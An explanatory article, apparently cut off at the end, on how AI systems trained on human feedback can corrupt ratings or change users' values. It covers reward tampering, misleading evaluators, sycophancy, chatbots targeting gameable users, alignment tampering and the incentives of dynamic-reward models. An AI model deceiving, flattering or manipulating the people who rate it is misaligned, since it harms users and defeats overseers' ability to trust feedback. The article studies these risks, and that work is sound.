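# Corrupting a person's feedback versus changing the person's values

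## Reward from human feedback and the two ways to influence it

Many AI systems learn from people's reactions. Chatbot developers ask raters which of two answers is better, video sites count what visitors click on, and training then pushes the system towards whatever drew good reactions. This mostly favours doing what people want, but a system can also raise its score by influencing the people who score it, in two ways. In feedback corruption, the system deceives, pressures or flatters a person into giving ratings that don't match their wishes, which have not changed. In value change, the system's influence leads the person to want something different, and their later ratings accurately reflect the new wishes.

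### Reward and feedback

The standard method for training a system on scores is reinforcement learning. The system, called an agent, takes actions, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward function is the rule that turns events into rewards. For some tasks, a programmer can write this rule down. In chess, for example, the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) uses a toy world where an agent pushes objects around a grid, and the reward at each moment is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks.

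No programmer can write down such a rule for a good summary or a tactful reply. Developers therefore collect feedback, meaning any signal a person gives that trains or steers the system, such as a rating, comparison, click or correction. They often use it to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how good a person would find an answer. The agent then trains on these predictions, which are much cheaper than having a person judge every attempt. Recommender systems tend to skip the reward model. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes the usual design, in which the reward comes directly from clicks and likes.

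Whether or not a system uses a reward model, its implemented reward function can differ from the intended one. The implemented reward function is the rule that actually computes the system's reward, including any mistakes. The intended reward function is the rule that would express what the person wants. Everitt and Hutter write the reward at time $t$ as $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ stands for the settings of the implemented rule. The intended reward is $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$. In one version of their grid world, the implemented rule wrongly rewards rocks at first. Visiting the user's square corrects it, while two other squares flip the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. The agent that collects the most reward rewrites its own reward rule by setting both rewards to +1, then collects all the rocks and diamonds.

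A milder fault occurs when the agent exploits a mistake in its reward rule without changing the rule. Continuing human feedback helps here, because users can rate such behaviour poorly as soon as they see it. Everitt and Hutter think this is promising, but they point out that it also lets the agent influence its reward through the user. The agent might keep the user from giving feedback at all, or manipulate the user into giving feedback that raises the reward but doesn't benefit the user.

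### World, belief, want and report

To rate an outcome, a person forms a belief about what happened, judges that believed outcome by what they want, and reports the judgment as a rating. The training process receives only the rating.

Feedback can fail to reflect what a person values even when nobody interferes with it. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob clicked because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice would probably like an article on federal politics more than Bob would.

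Deception corrupts feedback by giving the person a false belief about what the agent did. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, give the example of a summary that sounds credible but misses key points of the text. The reader still wants the key points, and she approves of the summary because she thinks it contains them. Everitt and Hutter mention a real agent that was supposed to grab an object but instead placed its hand so that a non-expert would think it was holding the object. They classify this as tampering with the *input* to the reward function, since the judge receives a misleading picture. In terms of its effect on the person, though, it is feedback corruption, because the judge wanted the object grasped before and after, and the approval wrongly indicated that the agent had grasped it. Pressure can corrupt feedback without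 changing the person's values or beliefs, as when she knows that an answer was poor and gives it five stars anyway.

Values are what a person wants, as distinct from what the person believes or says. Many of the papers call them "preferences". The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because many wants depend on beliefs. Someone who wants a supplement because she thinks it cures her insomnia will stop wanting it once she learns that it doesn't, but it would be odd to say that her values had changed, since she wanted it only to help her sleep. Likewise, a system that changes what she wants to buy by lying about the supplement is deceiving her rather than changing her values.

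Much of the literature does not distinguish between corrupting a person's feedback and changing the person's values. Kasirzadeh and Evans state that they use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the person by a single "cognitive state", which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Ward and colleagues discuss influence on preferences and mood together, although a headline can make a reader angry enough to click without changing what she wants. Combining these is harmless for many of the results in these works. But a result about the "cognitive state" applies both to a user the system has deceived and to one whose values it has changed, so drawing a conclusion about values in particular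 requires a further step.

### Mira's news assistant

In an invented example, Mira has a news assistant that serves her one item a day. She rates each item, and the rating is the assistant's reward. She values in-depth reports at +1 and outrage pieces (articles written to make the reader angry) at −1. An in-depth report is available only every other day, and on the other days the best item is worth 0 to her, so serving reports earns an average of 0.5 a day. Outrage pieces are available every day.

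Now suppose the assistant serves Mira outrage pieces for ten days and she rates each one −1, but from day 11 she rates them +1. The change in her ratings has two possible explanations.

In story F (for feedback), the assistant's influence makes her rate outrage pieces at +1 while she still values them at −1. Perhaps it flatters her whenever she gives a high rating, or nags her until she does. In story V (for values), ten days of exposure have made her value outrage pieces at +1, and she rates them honestly.

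| | Days 1–10 | From day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Story F: Mira's rating of an outrage piece | −1 | +1 |
| Story F: its value to her | −1 | −1 |
| Story V: Mira's rating of an outrage piece | −1 | +1 |
| Story V: its value to her | −1 | +1 |

The ratings are the same in both stories. The assistant gets −1 a day for ten days, then 1 a day from day 11 by serving outrage, which is twice what it would get for reports. Whether the later gain outweighs the early loss depends on how far into the future its training counts ratings.

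The stories differ in how Mira fares. In story F she is clearly worse off, because every outrage piece after day 10 adds 1 to the reward but leaves her worse off by 1. In story V the answer depends on which of her values we use to judge. By the values she holds from day 11 on, she gets something she likes every day, which reports could never have given her. By the values she held on day 1, she is losing 1 a day and has stopped noticing. The ratings are wrong about what Mira wants in story F, but in story V they are right at every point, so an objection to what the assistant did there must rest on something other than inaccurate ratings.

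### Reading a causal influence diagram

Researchers often analyse cases like these with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for variables and whose arrows never form a loop. Square nodes are the agent's decisions. Diamond nodes are its objective, which for Mira's assistant is the sum of her ratings over time. Round nodes, or chance nodes, are everything else. A solid arrow into a round or diamond node means causal influence. A dotted or dashed arrow into a square node is an information link, which shows what the agent can know when it decides. The decision can depend only on that information.

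In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explain the method with the example of a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online and who cares about the students' test results. The decision affects the results both directly and through attendance, which also depends on illness among the students. The lecturer also knows the reviews of a recent paper of theirs. Of these variables, the lecturer would use the decision to control attendance. Illness would be worth controlling if the lecturer could, but putting a lecture online doesn't make students more or less ill. The decision can't change the paper reviews either, and changing them wouldn't help anyone pass the test.

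An agent has a reason to influence a variable only if its decision can affect the variable and the variable affects its objective. An older definition required only the second condition. Carey and colleagues note that under that definition, a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, whether or not it could.

The version with both halves is the instrumental control incentive. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define it for a variable $X$ by comparing two expected values of the objective $U$. In simplified notation, the incentive exists when

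$$E[\,U(d^*, X(d))\,|\,o\,] \;\neq\; E[\,U(d^*, X(d^*))\,|\,o\,]$$

Here $o$ is what the agent knows when it decides, $d^*$ is the decision that an optimal policy (a best way of choosing actions, given the objective) picks on that knowledge, and $X(d)$ is the value that $X$ takes under a decision $d$. The right-hand side is the score the agent expects from $d^*$ when nothing is altered. The left-hand side is the score it expects if $X$ instead takes the value it would have had under some other decision $d$, while $d^*$ stays in place everywhere else. If the two sides differ for every optimal policy, control of $X$ is a means to the agent's score.

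In Mira's case, we treat the assistant's plan for the whole period as a single decision and assume the period is long enough for daily outrage to be the best plan. On day 11, Mira gives the outrage piece +1. If she had seen reports for the previous ten days instead, she would have given the same piece −1. The difference of 2 in that day's reward is entirely due to the earlier items' effect on Mira.

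The arrows in a diagram are enough to show whether such an incentive is possible, without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through $X$ to an objective node. In their example, a recommender picks posts, the posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence clicks, which are the objective. The diagram therefore admits an incentive to control the influenced opinions. It admits no such incentive on the user's earlier opinions, because they affect clicks but the posts don't affect them. Everitt and colleagues suggest one way in which the incentive might become real. It may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so a recommender could get more clicks by first showing posts that stir up strong emotions. Ward and colleagues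 find the same kind of path wherever a person gives feedback on what a system has done, even if the interaction is a single post and a single "like", because the person has to observe the behaviour before judging it.

A diagram can rule out an incentive, but it cannot prove that one exists or that a system acts on it. If there is no path, then either the decision does not affect $X$ or $X$ does not affect the objective, so the agent has nothing to gain through $X$, whatever the numbers are. If there is a path, the proof shows only that *some* set of numbers would create the incentive. Suppose Mira pressed +1 for every item, no matter what the assistant had shown her before. The diagram would be the same, but the assistant would gain no reward by influencing her. Kasirzadeh and Evans, who use "instrumental control incentive" for the path itself, also point out that even where influence would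 increase reward, the agent may never learn to use it in a given training run.

The method can reliably rule out an incentive only if the arrows in the diagram match the real causal relationships. If someone leaves out an arrow by mistake, the method may rule out an incentive that exists. It also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it doesn't rule out side effects. Everitt and colleagues point out that every optimal policy might affect a variable even when there is no incentive to do so, so a news assistant with nothing to gain from changing Mira's tastes could still change them.

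### How the two came apart

The worry about value change predates most of these terms. Kasirzadeh and Evans trace it to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who suggested that a recommender trained by reinforcement learning might learn to change its users' interests and beliefs as well as serve them. They also credit Krueger and colleagues, who described learning systems that change their own audience, either by attracting users who are easier to please or by changing the users they already have.

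Everitt and Hutter's version of August 2019 sorted tampering by the part of the reward process attacked: the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or the input to it. It had no separate category for value change. Its examples of feedback tampering include a social network that erodes a user's judgement and a drug that makes users approve of anything. The drug could fit either story about Mira, since it corrupts the user's feedback if she presses "approve" while still wanting what she wanted before, but changes her values if it leaves her truly content with whatever she gets. The difference hardly matters for an analysis of how an agent might interfere with the data behind its reward model, because the bad data look the same in both cases.

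The 2021 revision of Everitt and Hutter's paper is explicitly limited to agents that learn a fixed, intended task. The intended settings $\Theta_*$ have no time index, and the agent's actions cannot change them. This simplification is sensible for studying corrupted feedback, because it provides a fixed standard against which a rating can be wrong. However, story V cannot be written in the model, because there is no variable for what changes in that story.

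Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021, published 2023) made this central to their argument. They introduced the term "user tampering" for a recommender's manipulation of its users' opinions to increase engagement. They denied that this is a kind of reward function tampering, as earlier work had suggested it might be, because the recommender's reward function counts clicks in the same way throughout. The recommender changes the user, who is part of the environment. In their diagram, the user's hidden interests depend on past recommendations, whereas older models used a parameter that the agent's actions could not affect. This is a step towards the distinction between corrupted feedback and changed values, but not quite the same distinction, because their "interests" include beliefs.

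Later work dropped the fixed standard. In what Carroll and colleagues call dynamic-reward models, the person's reward function can change over time and the AI system can influence it. The assumption that people's wants are stable also looked weak. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed laypeople through repeated hypothetical decisions about who should receive a kidney. Some of their preferences shifted within days, and their choices alone were not enough to explain why.

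*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the discussion from single users to whole populations, and reports an argument by Kanwal and Tran that alignment should be concerned with regulating how AI systems influence the development of people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and objects only to shifts that are large or rapid and that come mainly from the system, especially when they leave the person worse off. On that view, story V is not wrong merely because Mira ended up wanting something new. It matters how far and how fast ten days of outrage moved her tastes from where they would otherwise have gone.

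## How an AI system comes to corrupt feedback

In story F, the assistant influenced the ratings Mira gave without changing what she wanted. A system can also corrupt feedback earlier, by misleading the evaluator or choosing whom to ask, or later, by replacing the person's answer with its own. The choice of whom to ask is the easiest of these to quantify.

### The expert and the fool

Everitt and Hutter add two people to their grid of rocks and diamonds, and the agent can visit either of them for feedback. Chance settles in advance what the user wants: the true values $\Theta_{*\text{diamond}}$ and $\Theta_{*\text{rock}}$ are each +1 or −1. The expert reports both correctly. The fool is happy with anything and reports +1 for both. A naive reward model copies the feedback $D$ straight into its estimates:

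$$(\hat\Theta_{\text{diamond}},\ \hat\Theta_{\text{rock}}) = (D_{\text{diamond}},\ D_{\text{rock}})$$

The user's benefit and the agent's reward are then

$$\text{benefit} = \Theta_{*\text{diamond}}\cdot n_{\text{diamond}} + \Theta_{*\text{rock}}\cdot n_{\text{rock}}$$

$$\text{reward} = \hat\Theta_{\text{diamond}}\cdot n_{\text{diamond}} + \hat\Theta_{\text{rock}}\cdot n_{\text{rock}}$$

where $n$ counts the objects in the goal area.

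Suppose the agent can bring in one diamond and two rocks, and the user wants diamonds but not rocks. After visiting the expert, the agent does best by bringing in only the diamond, for a reward of 1 and a benefit to the user of 1. After visiting the fool, it brings in everything for a reward of 3, but the user's benefit is 1 − 2 = −1. The agent can work out, without knowing anything about the user, that visiting the fool gives at least as much reward as visiting the expert, because no honest answer can make the reward for an object higher than +1. If the four combinations of wants are equally likely, the average reward is 1.5 after visiting the expert and 3 after visiting the fool, while the user's average benefit after a visit to the fool is 0.

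Everitt and Hutter also work through a smaller version, in which the agent starts with the expert's correct report that the user wants diamonds and has two actions left. An attempt to collect a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, an attempt to collect a rock always succeeds, and each collected object earns a reward of 1 if it matches the latest feedback. Two attempts at diamonds have an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the agent instead uses one action to ask the fool, who in this version always answers "rock", and the other to collect a rock, it is certain to get a reward of 1. So the agent replaces the expert's correct answer with the fool's wrong one, and the user gets no diamonds.

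In a causal influence diagram, the trouble lies on the path

$$\text{visit the fool} \to \text{fool's approval} \to \text{estimated values} \to \text{reward}$$

The designers meant the agent to use a different path, in which its action changes the state of the world and that state determines the reward. Both paths affect the same reward, so an agent that maximises reward will use whichever increases it more. Here the input is the fool's sincere approval, from which the reward model learns that rocks and diamonds are both worth +1. The error comes from the choice of whom to ask. The example fixes the user's values before the agent moves, so it assumes they don't change.

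### Leading questions and invented feedback

The agent can also corrupt feedback from the right person by asking a misleading question. In another of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds. It tells its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy great comfort in the afterlife, and the user answers "rocks". The reward model learns that the user prefers rocks. But the robot could predict the answer from the wording of its question alone, so the answer is no evidence of what the user wanted beforehand. A user who believes the claim is sincere in asking for rocks, but wants them only as a means to that comfort, just as someone might want a useless supplement because she thinks it will cure her insomnia.

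An AI system can also supply the feedback itself. Everitt and Hutter imagine a city that lets an AI system manage its water, traffic and public funds, and that collects residents' wishes through a web form. The system discovers that it can fill in the form, and it soon approves all of its own actions, including filling in the form. Its entries far outnumber the residents', so the reward model learns that whatever the system does is welcome. The error enters in the channel between the residents and the reward model. The residents' values have not changed, so a survey by post would expose the false feedback. In a cruder case, a robot has a feedback button on its head and presses it by banging its head against a wall.

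These are thought experiments. The evidence from trained language models is about influence on the person who does the rating.

### Misleading the evaluator

When a system deceives the evaluator about what it did, the reward model learns to score a failure that looks like a success as highly as a real success. The error starts in the evaluator's beliefs, often because they can't see part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes a case in which a model gives the user a welcome answer, secretly changes a file to make the answer appear true, and receives a high reward.

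Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model against a reward model built from human ratings. The researchers used two small models, one for questions about long stories and one for programming problems. In the story task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. They ran this task with two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one on people's judgements of such arguments. For programming, where they had too few human ratings, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with simple tests.

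They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 students experienced in Python, to judge outputs from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers ten. Nobody knew which version had produced an output. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Mistaken verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
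|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The evaluators were no less diligent, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained story model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first one.

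The design holds the evaluators' values fixed rather than measuring them. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only whether an output was correct and paid them more for a right verdict ($3 instead of $1.50 on the stories), so a change of taste could not have made a wrong answer right. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to showing that the ratings went wrong while the evaluators' aim stayed the same.

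Later work cast doubt on how the models had come to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using full stories, a newer language model and prompts for step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but they still did not see the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell.

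The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, adds that its authors would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result. It also prints a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say that common training software cuts texts in this way and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real people can't check a long article in a few minutes.

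The reply fairly describes hurried evaluators, but the 2024 paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither feature. The human study supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. People accepted more wrong answers from models whose training had rewarded plausibility with little or no check on truth. The study provides much less evidence about training in which the reward model can check whether answers are true.

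### Flattery and ratings from users

Flattery and pressure act later, between the person's judgement and the rating. If Mira presses +1 to stop the nagging, the reward model learns to score the outrage piece higher. If a user approves of an answer because it agrees with her, the reward model learns to reward agreement.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out when training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more prone to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth. Its main result is that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the answers that the reward model scores highly. Suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake, but 60% of its highest-scoring answers do. Training shifts the model towards the high-scoring answers, and so towards agreement. A slight bias among raters can be enough to skew the scores in favour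 of agreement, even if most raters would say they prefer the truth.

The risk is greater when the ratings come from the system's own users. A model usually has no information about individual paid annotators, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model does with this information. They had a second language model play the users and rate a chatbot's replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on those ratings, and repeated the process on new conversations with the updated chatbot. The chatbot started out safety-trained and well behaved in nearly all the settings.

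Within a few rounds of training, the system had learned to do harm in all four settings. When a ticket-booking tool returned an error, it claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip by bringing up the weather. It supported users' political opinions, however extreme. It encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or commit violence. When users were undecided about something harmful, such as starting to smoke, it left out the drawbacks.

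Williams and colleagues then made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. With 2% of users gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. It still did this when the background information no longer described these users as gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original, because the chatbot treated nearly everyone well.

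Because the users were simulated, the study assumes their values and can't show that those values stayed the same. The assumption is harmless in the booking case, where the user wants a ticket throughout and approves because she thinks she has one. It matters more for the drug users and the political partisans, because Williams and colleagues specified how these users would rate an answer but didn't separately specify what they valued. If a user wants only agreement, a thumbs-up for agreement is accurate feedback. The case of the undecided smoker is stranger, because the simulation gives the user a good experience after the harmful choice, and this leads to the higher ratings. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic.

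In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI reported that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Willison (2025) quotes the company's view that these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concedes that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

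This confirms Williams and colleagues' general worry. Chandna and colleagues also accept it; their doubts are about training on paid annotators. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, and it isn't evidence of the selective targeting seen in the simulation. OpenAI's account also doesn't establish what users wanted before and after. Reading the episode as feedback corruption assumes that people who approved of flattering answers had not come to value flattery for its own sake.

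### Alignment tampering

In the cases so far, a rating or an answer misrepresents what someone wants. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, describe how the training data can go wrong even when every evaluator picks the better answer. Their starting point is the way a reward model learns from comparisons. In the usual model, the probability that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

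$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference in reward matters, and the data don't record why the person preferred one answer. Suppose every good answer mentions some brand and every poor answer leaves it out. A reward of 2 for quality and 0 for the brand then fits the comparisons exactly as well as a reward of 1 for each.

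The model being trained writes the answers that people compare, so it can make a bias coincide with quality. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built a model that does this, using the word "AI" as a harmless stand-in for a bias. On prompts containing a common phrase, the model gave either good answers that used the word or poor answers that didn't. Another language model, GPT-4.1, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the training data paired the best with the worst. In 41.21% of pairs, the chosen answer contained the word and the rejected one did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. In a survey of human raters, the corresponding figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

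Training on these comparisons raised the share of answers containing the word from 19.4% to 100%. Yet when GPT-4.1 compared answers of similar content with and without the word, it chose the version without it 79.4% of the time. Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and self-preservation. This time they sampled up to 16 answers and kept the one with the highest reward, instead of training the models further. All nine biases became more common. The effect disappeared when biased and unbiased answers were equally good.

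Hahm and colleagues ran two follow-up tests to separate the possible causes. In the first, they replaced their reward model with four outside ones, none of which favoured the word. Picking the best of many answers still made the word more common, because this model's good answers tended to contain it. A fault in the model's outputs can therefore produce the bias without any fault in the feedback. In the second test, they used the reward model trained on the skewed comparisons to train two ordinary models in which the word had no link to quality. Use of the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. The skewed comparisons can therefore spread a bias by themselves, though much more weakly than in the main experiment.

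The raters had no evident reason to change their values, and the survey suggests that they chose answers for their quality. But Hahm and colleagues did not question the same people before and after exposure, so unchanged values are again an assumption, though a very plausible one. A bigger limit is that Hahm and colleagues engineered the link between bias and quality. They say it is still an open question whether this link arises in ordinary training.

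### Are these just mistakes by evaluators?

One could object that "tampering" is too strong a word for a model that fools a tired evaluator, since the model exploits a weakness that was already there. People often misjudge essays, job applicants and computer programs, and nobody accuses a confident student of tampering with an exam because the examiner missed an error. Everitt and Hutter themselves use the term *gaming*, not *tampering*, when an agent exploits a mistake in its reward rule without changing the rule.

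The objection is correct about the training in Wen and colleagues' experiment. They fixed the reward before training began, and the evaluators' verdicts never fed back into it. The model exploited a flawed reward, and the same flaw happened to mislead people. The objection would no longer apply if a developer used those verdicts to train the next reward model. Williams and colleagues' experiment does include this kind of feedback. Each round trains on ratings of the latest chatbot's replies, so the replies affect the data that determine which later behaviour earns reward.

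Even in the first case, training the model added to the evaluators' errors. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted more wrong answers after training in all three set-ups, with the same time limit and pay. The evaluators may have had the same weakness before, but the extra errors came from the trained model's outputs. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions would average out random slips but not these errors. The model doesn't have to intend any of this. A chatbot that behaves badly only with the few users who will approve of it is following its reward closely.

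The objection is strongest against alignment tampering, where the raters may make no mistake. Hahm and colleagues distinguish it from reward tampering on another ground, which is that it reinforces a particular unwanted behaviour, whereas a reward tamperer interferes with the process to get more reward. The word is still justified because the model wrote both answers in every pair and so determined which comparisons the raters could make.

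## How an AI system comes to change what a person wants

In story V, Mira's assistant changes her tastes because some wants are easier to satisfy than others. Her ratings are accurate throughout, so mistaken feedback can't be the cause. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction. Reassurance about her health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well does, so the assistant learns to reassure her and go along with her bad diet. In the end, Alice eats badly and is truly satisfied.

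The assistant can learn to do this without being designed to. If reassurance on Monday leads to better ratings on Friday, training reinforces reassurance. The reward is the same whether the assistant has found meals that suit Alice better or she has become less particular.

### Dynamic-reward models

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has a single fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a dynamic-reward model (DR-MDP), which they write as

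$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states of the world, and $A$ is the set of actions the AI system can take. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in, which include beliefs and moods as well as values. The transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score the person would give a step while in cognitive state $\theta$. Because $T$ covers $\theta$ as well as $s$, the system's actions can change the person's reward function just as they can change the state of the world.

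Each $R_\theta$ scores every possible step, including steps the person would take in a different cognitive state. People do have opinions of this kind. Someone can object today to a future in which she is happily manipulated. The same step can therefore have several scores, and the designer has to choose which one counts. One choice, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, scores each moment by the person's cognitive state at that moment:

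$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$H$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. The objective sounds fair because the person living through each moment judges it. A recommender that learns from clicks by reinforcement learning maximises roughly the same objective, because each click comes from the user as she is when she clicks. This holds whether or not the recommender's designers have thought about changing values.

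One of their examples shows how this can go wrong even when the person would rather be left alone both before and after the system influences her. In her original state, she gives a step 5 points if the system leaves her alone and 0 if it influences her. In her influenced state, she gives 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points, but influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The extra reward comes from moving her into a state where she scores everything higher. Adding these points together also assumes that 20 points from the influenced person are worth four times as much as 5 points from the original one.

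An AI system can change what a person wants by changing what she does, without persuading her of anything. Carroll and colleagues describe a version of the video game *Overcooked* in which a robot and a person make soup together. On top of the game's score, each onion the person delivers is worth $\theta$ to her and each plate is worth $1-\theta$. Delivering an onion moves $\theta$ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0, so she comes to enjoy whatever she does. A soup needs three onions and one plate, so it can give 3 extra points to someone who cares only about onions but only 1 to someone who cares only about plates. If she starts out caring only about plates, the robot can gain by blocking them until she gives up and carries onions. After three onions, her $\theta$ has risen from 0 to 7/8, and she now likes carrying onions without having any false beliefs about onions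 or plates.

### The conspiracy example

In another example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. The original Bob scores each act of influence at −100 and each step of doing nothing at +10. He wants the system never to show him such material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. The influenced Bob scores each act of influence at +100 and always wants to see the material. The first act of influence therefore scores −100, because the original Bob scores it, and each later one scores +100.

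| Horizon (steps) | Total for doing nothing | Total for influencing Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

With any horizon longer than two steps, the plan that maximises real-time reward is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. (Two tables in the paper's appendix imply lower thresholds, but they don't fit these numbers.)

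A defender of real-time reward could accept this result. If the rewards are right, Bob has one bad step followed by many good ones, so perhaps the system should influence him. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument assumes we can add up rewards over time and compare the scores of two versions of Bob. One could try to protect the original Bob by making his objection grow with the horizon, since he objects to every later step of life as a conspiracy theorist. But then the influenced Bob could raise his scores in response, and the escalation would never end.

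The same numbers also fit a less sinister case. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once it has, she feels energised and is glad of the nudges. The trainer has the same incentive to change Diana as the other system has to change Bob, so we can't tell from the incentive alone whether the influence is wrong.

### Long horizons and Mira's break-even

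Influence brings a quick benefit in Bob's case because it works in a single step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where it takes longer. They assume a finite model in which the outcome of every action is certain and the person has two possible reward functions, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$. She starts with the old one, an influence action in some reachable state gives her the new one, and she can't return to the old one.

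Let $\bar r(\pi, s, \theta)$ be the long-run average real-time reward per step when the system follows policy $\pi$, starting from state $s$ and reward function $\theta$. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some $\epsilon > 0$,

$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_{\text{new}}) \;-\; \max_{\pi_0}\, \bar r(\pi_0, s_0, \theta_{\text{old}}) \;>\; \epsilon$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state, $s'$ is the state just after the influence action, and $\pi_0$ ranges over the policies that never change the person. Then, for every sufficiently long horizon, all the policies that maximise $U_{\text{RT}}$ change her.

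In other words, if the system can average more reward with the changed person than with the unchanged one, changing her is the best plan over a long enough horizon. The proof works because the reward lost in getting to the influence action is fixed, while the advantage afterwards grows in proportion to the number of steps and eventually exceeds any such loss. The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and it doesn't strictly cover Bob, who can go back to his original state.

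It does cover Mira, if her taste for outrage lasts and the state of the world includes how many outrage pieces she has seen. The assistant averages 1 a day once her tastes have changed, compared with 0.5 a day for serving reports. After $T$ days, where $T$ is at least 10, the totals are

$$\text{outrage: } -10 + (T - 10) = T - 20 \qquad\qquad \text{reports: } 0.5\,T$$

On day 10 the outrage plan is 15 points behind. It then gains 0.5 points a day on the other plan and catches up at $T = 40$, when both total 20. An assistant that adds up ratings over a month therefore gets a higher total by sticking to reports, but over two months it gets a higher total by changing Mira's tastes.

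The break-even point also depends on how quickly the assistant can change her. If it takes $n$ days, the outrage total is $-n + (T-n)$, which equals $0.5\,T$ when $T = 4n$. An assistant that could change her tastes in three days would break even on day 12. The better a system is at changing people, the shorter the horizon over which changing them produces a higher total.

Many systems have no fixed end date. Instead they use a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 that makes each day's reward count for slightly less than the previous day's. If we treat reports as earning an even 0.5 a day, the discounted totals over an unlimited future are

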